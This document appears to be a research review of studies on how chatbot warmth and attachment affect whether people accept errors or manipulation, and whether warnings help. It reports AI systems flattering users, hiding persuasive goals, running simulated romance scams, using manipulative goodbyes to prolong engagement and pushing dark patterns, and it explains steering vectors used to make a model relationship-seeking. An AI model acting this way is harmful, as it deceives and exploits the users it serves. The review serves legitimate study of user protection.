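Some companions express warmth by claiming a relationship with the user, which seems to put other people off. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. They told it to give the chatbot a particular behavior, such as claiming a romance with the user or describing its own emotions, and included ordinary conversations for comparison. In one example, a user asks whether a book about the Rosetta Stone is a credible source. The chatbot says the book should be reliable and calls the user "my dear". When the user asks how it can be sure, it replies, "I'm always sure when it comes to you!"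 and adds that it checked the credentials.

The researchers asked 628 Americans, and then 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria, to rate conversations like this one. In both studies, when a chatbot claimed to have a relationship with the user, raters felt less emotional trust in it and were less willing to rely on it, although the drops were about a third as large in the second study. Emotional trust and willingness to rely on a chatbot also fell when it mentioned having friends or family of its own. In the first study, women and older people reacted more negatively to companion-like behavior in general.

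These raters were reading a stranger's conversation, and 44% of those in the first study had never used AI. Someone who has chosen a romantic companion app probably wants endearments, which are much more out of place in an answer about the Rosetta Stone. Anthis and colleagues warn that their approach limits what they can conclude about people who use the AI directly.

Trust ratings are also an imperfect guide to what people do. In the population quiz, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take its advice more often. A reader who finds "my dear" creepy might still follow the advice that comes with it.

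The ratings support showing a conversation to someone else. A friend may distrust a reply that the user finds touching, even if the friend can't tell whether it is true.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they asked people to do, what depended on the answer and how they measured the result.

| Task | Stakes | Warmth or attitude studied | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
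| Answer six hard questions | 10 pence a question | Praise and emojis | Agreement with wrong answers | Higher with the warm chatbot |
| Judge a fictional flood budget | None | Praise, emojis and tailored analogies | Confidence in experts and final decision | Warmth alone reduced persuasion; no detectable effect on decisions |
| Compare countries' populations | None | Belief in ChatGPT's intelligence and feelings | Switching to its answer | More switching with perceived intelligence, slightly less with perceived feelings |
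| Chat about food or sleep | None, though the facts concern health | Closeness after small talk | Belief change after a correction | Closeness mattered only when the chatbot corrected itself |
| Read simulated conversations | None | Companion-like behavior, including endearments | Rated trust | Lower with claims of a relationship |

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different outcomes. Only the experiment with six hard questions randomly varied warmth and then counted how many wrong answers people accepted. It found an effect, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.03 in one of several analyses), so researchers should repeat the experiment before companies or regulators rely on it.

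The results of that experiment and the flood budget experiment conflict directly, because both randomly varied warmth and measured what people chose. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters mainly when people feel uncertain, and that uncertainty didn't bother participants in the flood experiment much because a wrong decision had no personal consequences. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since participants in the quiz had only pennies at stake.

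The kind of judgment may matter more. Participants in the flood experiment could weigh reasons for and against the budget. Those in the quiz often had a chatbot's answer, a few websites that disagreed, and no good way to choose between them, so tone could sway them more. If that is right, warmth should have the most influence on questions that users can't judge for themselves. Many questions people ask a companion are like that, but no experiment here varied how easy the question was to judge.

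Chance could also explain the difference. The quiz result is consistent with either a small or a large effect, and the flood experiment was not precise enough to rule out a small one.

The case for perceived competence has a different weakness. Researchers measured how capable participants thought the chatbot was, but mostly did not vary it. A comparison of two chatbots, Dr. Kerry and Drew, comes closest to an exception. Participants who met both rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.6 out of 7 and Drew's at 4.7, but Dr. Kerry's corrections were not detectably more effective than Drew's or a web page's. A better test would give people the same wrong answer while varying both whether the chatbot seems capable and whether it seems caring, in all four combinations. Researchers could then separate the two causes and see whether seeming caring matters more when the question is personal.

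### A few minutes of friendliness

People say they like a chatbot after little contact with it. After a single session, every group rated Drew above 6 out of 7 for social attraction, and one participant felt as if they had known it for some time. This is still far from attachment as Bowlby defined it. Participants had come to Drew for a paid study, not for comfort when upset, and they had little reason to be distressed when the study ended.

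Several days of brief, friendly chats may not be enough to increase trust in AI, either. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 students in Singapore chat with ChatGPT as a friend for about five minutes a day over five days, and keep a journal for another five days. The students rated AI as much more empathetic after the chats than after the journaling (68 against 52 out of 100), but their trust in AI, liking for it and dependency on it were about the same. The study did not test how the students responded to misbehavior, but it shows that someone can find a chatbot understanding without trusting or needing it more.

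The most relevant evidence in these experiments on real companion users is an exploratory result from the population quiz. The more often people used apps such as Replika and Character.AI, the more consciousness they attributed to ChatGPT, but the less they took its advice. Each step up an eight-step scale of use was associated with about 2 percentage points less switching. The view that attachment lowers people's guard predicts the opposite, but Colombatto and colleagues asked only how often people used such apps, not whether they felt attached to a companion. Even users who were attached to one were getting advice about population figures from ChatGPT, and they might have responded differently if their own companion had told them something false.

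## Does a growing bond change what people accept?

The chats in the warmth experiments were too brief for a bond to form. The studies most relevant to attachment therefore follow people for days or weeks, or examine conversations that people had for their own reasons. Researchers can use these studies to ask whether people accept more from a chatbot as they grow closer to it.

If attached users do accept more misbehavior, the bond is not necessarily the cause. Lonely or distressed people may bond more readily and also be easier to mislead, in which case they would accept more bad advice even from a chatbot they had never used before. Companies could protect users by designing companions to encourage attachment less, but only if the bond is the cause. If vulnerability causes both the bond and the acceptance, the same people would remain just as easy to mislead and would need protection starting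 with their first conversation.

### Who forms a bond

Vulnerability alone can make a harmless bond look harmful. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and that lonely users accept 60% of a chatbot's bad advice and the others accept 40%, whether or not they are attached. If 120 of the lonely users and 80 of the other 800 become attached, attached users will accept 52% of the bad advice on average, compared with 42% for unattached users.

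| Invented users | Lonely | Not lonely | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 120 | 80 | 52% |
| Not attached | 80 | 720 | 42% |

A survey would find that attached users accept bad advice at a rate 10 percentage points higher than other users, even though the bond had no effect on what they accept. Comparing lonely users only with other lonely users would remove the gap, but researchers can do this only for traits they have thought to measure.

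People who bond with chatbots seem to differ from others beforehand. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) cite a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who initially trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it became more dependent on it. They also cite research linking loneliness to trust in chatbots and emotional connection with them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which using a chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But participants who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

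This evidence is about who bonds. The selection argument holds only if those people are also easier to mislead, and the evidence for that is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots affected people with few social ties no more than anyone else. In Lozano's lie-detection test, people who fear rejection doubted more statements, both true and false. If many attached users are like them, selection could hide some of the harm that a bond does.

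Noticing misbehavior can also determine who becomes attached. Someone who catches a companion in a lie during the first week may delete it and never form a bond. Attached users would then have missed more lies than average, even if the bond had not affected anyone's judgment.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Since researchers can't assign people to be attached, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned them a chatbot that encourages attachment. The study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta.

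Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the model's replies were. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates this list in successive layers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. To find theirs, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking; for instance, it claimed personal experiences or expressed feelings or a lasting interest in the user. The other was more distant. The researchers adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

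During the trial, the model's activations at layer 31 changed as follows:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual when λ is 0, is very friendly and personal at +1, and is cold and formal at −1.

A written instruction to act like a close friend would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of an instruction. When the researchers simulated users asking the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

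The 3,534 participants came from two trials. In the main one, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each was randomly assigned one of five settings of λ, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of their earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

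Each week, participants in the main trial rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, as a measure of separation distress. Their ratings were 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale with the friendly settings than with the cold ones. Participants also felt more understood by the friendly versions, by 10.3 points. Because participants were assigned to versions at random, the chatbot's manner must have caused these differences. Bonds with chatbots therefore depend partly on how the chatbot behaves, and not only on how lonely the user is.

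The effect is modest, though, and people can still differ widely. It is also the difference between friendly chatbots and unusually cold ones. When the researchers scored 100 language models, the median release from 2025 was about as friendly as the steered model at a λ of 0.28, so the difference between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one would probably be smaller. Signs of attachment peaked at a λ of 0.5 and were weaker at full strength, so more friendliness did not always mean more attachment.

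Liking and attachment moved in different directions over the month. In the first session, participants found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. End-of-week sadness increased, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They were also about to lose a paid task, but that was true at every setting. A short experiment that finds people like a warm chatbot may therefore reveal little about how attached they would become to it.

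### Whether participants followed its advice

Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the friendly settings, but this score combines two statements and doesn't measure how much advice people followed. One statement was that the participant wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, which is closer to a sign of attachment. The other was that they had used information from the AI or acted on its advice that week. Someone could agree with that after looking up a recipe the AI had mentioned. The researchers also did not record whether the advice was good, and people should follow good advice.

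The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner. Participants who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, even though they rated the AI as 4.3 points less helpful. This is probably partly because a policy debate gives people little advice to act on. Still, users who mostly talk to a companion about their own lives would have many more chances to follow bad advice, however they feel about the companion.

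Participants rated the friendly and cold versions about equally helpful, only 0.2 points apart. This is some evidence against the idea that attachment makes a chatbot seem more capable, which is one way it could lead people to accept errors. The evidence is indirect, because a person can find a chatbot no more useful than before and still be more inclined to believe it.

Kirk and colleagues did not test whether participants could detect misbehavior, but they did collect data relevant to persuasion. In the policy conversations, the AI argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support before and afterward. Comparing these changes across the five settings would show whether a month with a friendlier chatbot makes people easier to persuade, but the main results do not include this comparison.

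Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to the bond, because the steering vector changed more than friendliness. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. If people with the friendly versions had accepted more falsehoods, it might have been because they heard more falsehoods or because the chatbot agreed with them more.

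A follow-up could avoid most of this problem. Researchers could spend a month creating bonds of different strengths in the same way, then give every participant the same mix of true and false messages from the same model. Any difference in what they believed would have to come from what the month had done to them, not from what the chatbot was telling them at the time. (A month of constant agreement might change people in other ways too, so the friendly and cold versions would have to be about equally sycophantic.)

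### Five days of advice about relationships

Closeness and willingness to take advice can grow together within a week. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) analyzed data from 992 people who asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One remembered earlier conversations, another knew the participant's answers to a long survey, and the third had no personal information.

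Participants' feelings of closeness to all three versions of the AI rose by an average of 0.15 points per session, and their reported willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08 points. The students in Singapore who chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for five minutes a day did not trust AI more after five days than they had before, so longer conversations about personal problems may have a stronger effect.

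The parallel rise does not show that closeness made people more willing to take advice. Participants also found the chatbot more competent and more useful each day, and perceived competence rose almost as much as closeness. They could have become more willing to take its advice because they had found its earlier advice good. The topics also changed, apparently in the same order for everyone, from the values behind a healthy relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the last. A session on planning naturally produces more advice that people can use than a session on values.

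Personalization made no detectable difference to closeness, so it can't help separate these explanations. At first, though, participants with either personalized version were less willing to follow the chatbot's suggestions than those with the plain version. This gap was measured after the first session, during which the version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, so the researchers think its different instructions may explain the gap.

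At the end of the week, participants did a task that came close to testing whether they would accept the chatbot's errors. The chatbot suggested alternative uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and participants believed their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Users of the personalized versions accepted about as many impossible suggestions as users of the plain version. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and may be due to chance.

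This doesn't show whether a bond makes people accept errors, because all three groups felt about equally close to the chatbot. Participants also did the task only once, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted fewer impossible suggestions on the first day.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that future studies check whether changes in how people see a chatbot come before changes in how they treat it, but they make no causal claim about closeness. For example, researchers could ask whether people who feel unusually close to a chatbot on Tuesday accept more of its advice on Wednesday, after allowing for how much they accepted on Tuesday. That would at least show which change came first. The reverse order is also plausible, since good advice can make people feel close to whoever gives it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes participants who came to depend on a chatbot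 for advice after it had repeatedly supported them.

One result suggests that such a habit could reduce outside checks on the chatbot. By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Users of the plain version and the version with a memory had become less comfortable asking people.

### Trust in a partner who asks for a favor

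Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, compared a language model with human operators in simulated romance scams, in which criminals win a victim's trust over weeks before asking for money. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was a language model. Both partners followed the same general plan for building trust, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

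Volunteers reported more trust in the language model than in the human operators (p = 0.007), and 46% complied with the model's request, compared with 18% for the operators. Greater trust therefore coincided with greater compliance, as the first view would predict.

The evidence linking trust to compliance is weaker than it looks. The study had so few volunteers that the gap in compliance amounts to about six people. The human operators recommended a puzzle app and the language model a productivity app, so some volunteers may have found one app more appealing. The language model may also have asked more persuasively. Average trust and compliance for each partner do not show whether the volunteers who trusted a partner most were the ones who complied.

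The study shows that a language model can build trust over a week and get people to do what it suggests, but not that the trust impaired their judgment, because installing a harmless app at a friend's suggestion is not a mistake. The volunteers also thought they were texting a person, so their trust is not evidence that people bond with what they know is a chatbot.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

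A company could use a familiar chatbot to change people's minds without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this works. They built a general assistant and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 participants entered the main experiment. Over the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified assistant throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

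Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, and by 0.36 standard deviations on the three-question scale.

The hidden arguments had little effect partly because they were rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The researchers estimated the effect on those it did reach by dividing the average effect by the increase in the share of people who received an argument:

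0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open ones.

Participants' trust in the assistant rose slightly during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The persuasion that followed moved participants who already trusted the assistant by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who did not. The direction of this difference fits the first view, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference. The researchers also did not measure attachment, which is different from trust in a useful assistant.

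The study did measure something close to noticing. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group agreed slightly more than others that the assistant was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased, by 0.13 and 0.12 points on five-point scales. They used and trusted it as much as other participants did, but were a little less willing to keep using it after the study. These averages include many people who had nothing to notice, so they can't show what share of those who saw the arguments recognized them. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive messages, which probably made them more watchful than ordinary users.

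Hidden persuasion by a companion might face fewer obstacles. Few people bring up basic income with a chatbot, but a companion that tries to keep its user online has an opportunity every time the user says goodbye. It also doesn't need to introduce an unrelated subject, because the conversation is already about the relationship. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a familiar assistant can't easily change political opinions in passing, but much weaker evidence about whether a companion can persuade a user to stay up another hour.

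### Attachment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study to link attachment with being misled was observational. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

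The paper distinguishes potential from actualized disempowerment. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could have one of these effects, for example because Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is watching them. The disempowerment is actualized if the transcript contains signs that the effect occurred. For example, the user might report confronting a supposed conspirator, or might send a breakup message that Claude wrote and then express regret in words like "it wasn't me".

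Both are rare in ordinary use.

| Sign in the transcript | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Actualized false beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Actualized actions against the user's values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Actualized value judgments that are not the user's own | None found | – |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Most conversations with Claude aren't for companionship, so the rates on a companion app could be quite different.

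The researchers also rated four characteristics that might make disempowerment more likely. One was attachment, rated from none to severe, with "you understand me better than anyone" as an example of the moderate level. Another was authority projection, which means treating the AI's judgment as superior to one's own. The other two were vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, and dependence on the AI to get through the day. Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, actualization became more common as each characteristic increased, and it was most strongly associated with attachment and authority projection.

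This is the most direct evidence so far that attached users of a chatbot are misled more often. Attachment also had a stronger association with actualization than vulnerability did, which seems to count against the idea that vulnerability explains everything. But testing that idea would require comparing attached and unattached users who were equally vulnerable, and Sharma and colleagues examined each characteristic separately. The result for authority projection fits the evidence that people follow chatbots they consider capable, and many users may both love a chatbot and defer to it.

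One model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated both the attachment and the outcome from the same transcript. If a user's declarations of love made the model more likely to rate the rest of the conversation as harmful, the two ratings would be correlated even if attached users were misled no more than others. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as mild would still count as within one level.

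Attached users may also be more likely to tell the chatbot that they followed its advice. Suppose that 10% of both attached and unattached users act on a harmful suggestion. If half of the attached users who do so report it in the same conversation, but only a tenth of the others do, the transcripts will show actualization in 5% of conversations with attached users and 1% of the rest. Longer conversations create a similar problem, because someone who exchanges 200 messages has more chances both to express affection and to mention having followed the chatbot's advice.

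A false belief could also lead to the bond. A user who believes that relatives are plotting against them may become attached to the only listener who agrees, and Claude's sycophancy would then have strengthened both the belief and the bond. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and did not follow users over time, so they could not tell which came first.

Their evidence about noticing is limited to what users wrote. People who regretted a message recognized the problem only after acting on Claude's advice. Most of those who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

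User ratings suggest something similar. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. People seem to rate these conversations well until they recognize the harm. The researchers did not report attached users' ratings separately, so it is unknown whether a bond makes people slower to recognize it.

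## Does noticing manipulation help people resist it?

A warning protects people only if knowing about the manipulation changes what they do. Noticing is the first of four steps that end in leaving the companion or reporting it, so an attached user might do well on every detection test and still go along with the manipulation.

Some evidence suggests that people can notice manipulation and still not resist it, even without an emotional bond. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them toward sponsored products. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. In another experiment cited in the paper, people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product.

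### A dog that barks at dark patterns

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether helping people notice manipulation changes what they do. They had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation about social media with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each conversation, the chatbot used five dark patterns at fixed points. It flattered the participant, favored one product over another, claimed human feelings or memories, raised a topic the participant hadn't, and encouraged something harmful, such as putting clients' names in the presentation. The researchers then counted how often participants chose what the chatbot was pushing. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than one nearby.

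Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups of 30. One group had no help, and two read definitions of the five patterns beforehand. For the other two, an animated dog beside the chat barked whenever a separate AI model detected a dark pattern. The dog named the suspected pattern and asked a question meant to make the participant reconsider.

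| Group | Planted dark patterns flagged | Choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Definitions beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Definitions, plus writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Immediate warning, easy to dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning, typed reply required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Eighty percent of participants flagged none of the planted dark patterns. Immediate warnings that people could dismiss cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, the only statistically significant difference in the table. Only 13% of this group picked the worse hotel, compared with 50% of the group without help. Yet they flagged hardly any more messages, and afterward they did not report seeing more dark patterns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognizing manipulation and resisting it may be distinct outcomes. (The groups were too small to show that immediate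 warnings work better than definitions, or that requiring a typed reply makes a warning less effective.)

This is weaker evidence for resistance without awareness than it seems, because someone who has just watched a dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it too. The published error rates imply that people in the group with dismissible warnings saw about 13 warnings each, so they almost certainly noticed something. Still, when asked how present dark patterns had been, they answered 3.1 on average on a seven-point scale. Perhaps they disagreed with the warnings, since about a third were for messages without a planted pattern. They may also have noticed the flattery and not minded it.

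The planted patterns were recognizable to people looking for them. Two researchers read 150 randomly chosen messages without knowing which contained a planted pattern. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 planted messages and in only 2 of the 99 ordinary ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.2. The researchers had written definitions and no other task, whereas participants were trying to plan a trip. Even participants who had read definitions flagged only about one planted pattern in ten. Most participants therefore probably missed the patterns, or didn't bother to report them, because they were focused on planning the trip.

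Participants flagged flattery 4.0% of the time and followed the accompanying suggestion 77.0% of the time. They flagged claims of human feeling or experience most often, at 14.0%, but still followed 73.3% of those suggestions. These figures are not enough to tell whether noticing manipulation helped people resist it, because they don't show whether the people who flagged a message were the ones who followed its suggestion. The researchers also did not compare these figures with how often people accepted ordinary suggestions, and a suggestion can be good even if it comes with manipulation. For example, a participant might find it absurd that a chatbot remembers the smell of bread and still want to visit the bakery it suggests.

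Participants who trusted AI more complied more (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of dark patterns (−0.33). Trust may have made people less vigilant, but the researchers measured it after the tasks, and people who had noticed manipulation would naturally report less trust. Participants who scored higher on a separate test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more often but did not comply less.

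### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Manipulation by companion apps is easiest to study when a user says goodbye, because the user has just stated what they want to do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in between 11% and 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data. The share could exceed half in very long conversations.

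They then collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then said it was leaving. Two researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the figure was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated" (*'I exist solely for you, remember?'*, 2025).

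The exact figure depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone, and if those replies don't count, the rate falls to roughly a quarter. Some apps also offer characters created by users, and a possessive reply from one of these may be part of the role. The audit shows how often users are likely to get such replies, but not whether the companies intended them. But even by the stricter count, an attached user who says goodnight every evening would get one at least every few days on most of these apps.

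To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. (The paper's abstract counts four experiments, but its text describes three besides the audit.)

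| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Objected, among those who replied | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | – | 46 |
| Hint at something still to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 4% | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 33% | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 11% | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 6% | 48 |
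| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 21% | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than a neutral farewell. The largest reported effect was a 14-fold increase in engagement, a ratio that is high mainly because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the increase was about three messages and 82 seconds. That is little extra time for one evening, but a companion can use these tactics every night.

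The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which exploits fear of missing out. It makes people curious about something they have to stay to hear.

To explain the effects, the researchers asked participants how curious, angry or guilty they had felt right after the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. A feeling can explain why people stayed only if the reply changed that feeling and people who felt it more also stayed longer. Curiosity passed this test for the hint, but enjoyment did not. In another experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who received a neutral farewell (both about 57 out of 100). Their curiosity was much higher, at 68 against 51. (People reported these feelings only after the conversation had ended, so they may not have remembered them accurately.)

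Anger, by contrast, helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they spent more time. Angry participants seem to have written brief replies to correct or rebuke the chatbot, such as "Are you threatening me?" Someone who writes that has noticed the manipulation and judged it wrong. Some of the extra engagement was therefore resistance, although in the data these participants look more engaged than those who left quietly.

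Many people also kept replying out of politeness. Of 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, about three-quarters included a repeated wish to leave, and 43% of people were polite about it. One participant reassured a companion that had expressed fear of being left alone, telling it "You have been more than enough". Politeness can keep someone in a conversation even after they have decided to go. These participants had spent only 15 minutes with a chatbot, so the effect doesn't depend on a bond.

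People who only read the exchanges rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Grabbing the user's arm and pleading not to be left made readers much more inclined to quit and to complain to others, but the hint had no detectable effect on either. De Freitas says in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people aren't very good at detecting manipulation that relies on fear of missing out. The ratings suggest that they can detect it when a researcher asks, but that it doesn't bother them much. Nobody asks in a real chat, and according to truth-default theory, people then have little reason to become suspicious.

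These experiments can't show whether noticing the hint helps someone ignore it, because the readers were not the people who had stayed to chat. Later work by De Freitas suggests that it does. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), announcing a talk about the research, reports that when people perceive manipulative intent, curiosity does less to keep them talking, and calls this "an important cognitive defense". If so, noticing protects people against the most effective tactic, which is also the one they object to least.

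### A label and a statement of purpose

The simplest kind of warning is to tell people that they are talking to an AI. But Michal Luria, who studies relationships between people and computers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users already know this.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared labeling a chatbot as AI with also disclosing its goal. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. A third of participants saw no notice, and another third saw a prominent label saying that they were talking to an AI. The rest saw the same label and a statement that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and hide that goal, along with the position it would argue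 for. All three groups talked to the same chatbot.

| Notice | Average increase in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and statement of purpose | 6.3 |

The label made no detectable difference, even though 98% of those who saw it remembered it. In each of the three groups, 98% to 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label thought they remembered one.

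The statement of purpose cut persuasion roughly in half. People who saw it argued against the chatbot more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. About 15% of them explicitly disagreed in the chat, compared with 7% of the others. Awareness and resistance rose together, unlike in the experiment with the barking dog.

People seem to need specific information to resist manipulation. Everyone in the study knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign for the policy, and participants who saw no notice still leaned toward agreeing that the chatbot was trying to influence them (about 4.6 on a seven-point scale). The notice raised that rating by only about 0.6 points but had a large effect on persuasion. The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered most, because participants learned about the chatbot's aim, method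 and secrecy together.

The chatbot still persuaded people who knew its purpose, but that doesn't mean they failed to resist, because a person can recognize a sales pitch and still find the argument sound. Some people may also have resisted good arguments because they distrusted the source. To show that the statement improved judgment, researchers would have to check whether it made people reject weak arguments more than strong ones.

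A similar notice on a companion might tell users that the companion has instructions to keep them talking. That would be useful if a company had written such an instruction, but sycophancy often comes from training on what users like, so there is no hidden instruction to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that the notice's accuracy depends on the company's honesty, so they argue that outsiders should be able to audit the notice.

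### Warnings that explain each attempt

The largest reduction in influence came from warnings that continued throughout the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

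About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a small tag under it with the kind of pressure the reply applied. Participants could open a reply to see the manipulative wording highlighted, an explanation of how the tactic might be affecting them, and the hidden aim it served. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

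Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the harmful aim, compared with 3.3 points with it. DISARM users also rated the chatbot's intentions lower (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0 among other participants) and considered its advice more biased. Their intention to follow the advice fell too, but by less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions (0.52 standard deviations against 0.84). People can conclude that an adviser is dishonest and still plan to follow some of its advice, so Smith and colleagues argue that awareness alone should not count as successful protection.

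The researchers also classified the 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote. Users continued the conversation without pushback in 40.5% of them, disputed what the chatbot was saying in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in 4.6%. These figures may make DISARM users seem more passive than they were, because they appear to include messages sent before the first warning, about three of the eight each person sent. People who cooperated more moved further toward the harmful aim. Those who confronted the chatbot about its motives did not reliably move less toward it, but such confrontations were rare and these are only correlations.

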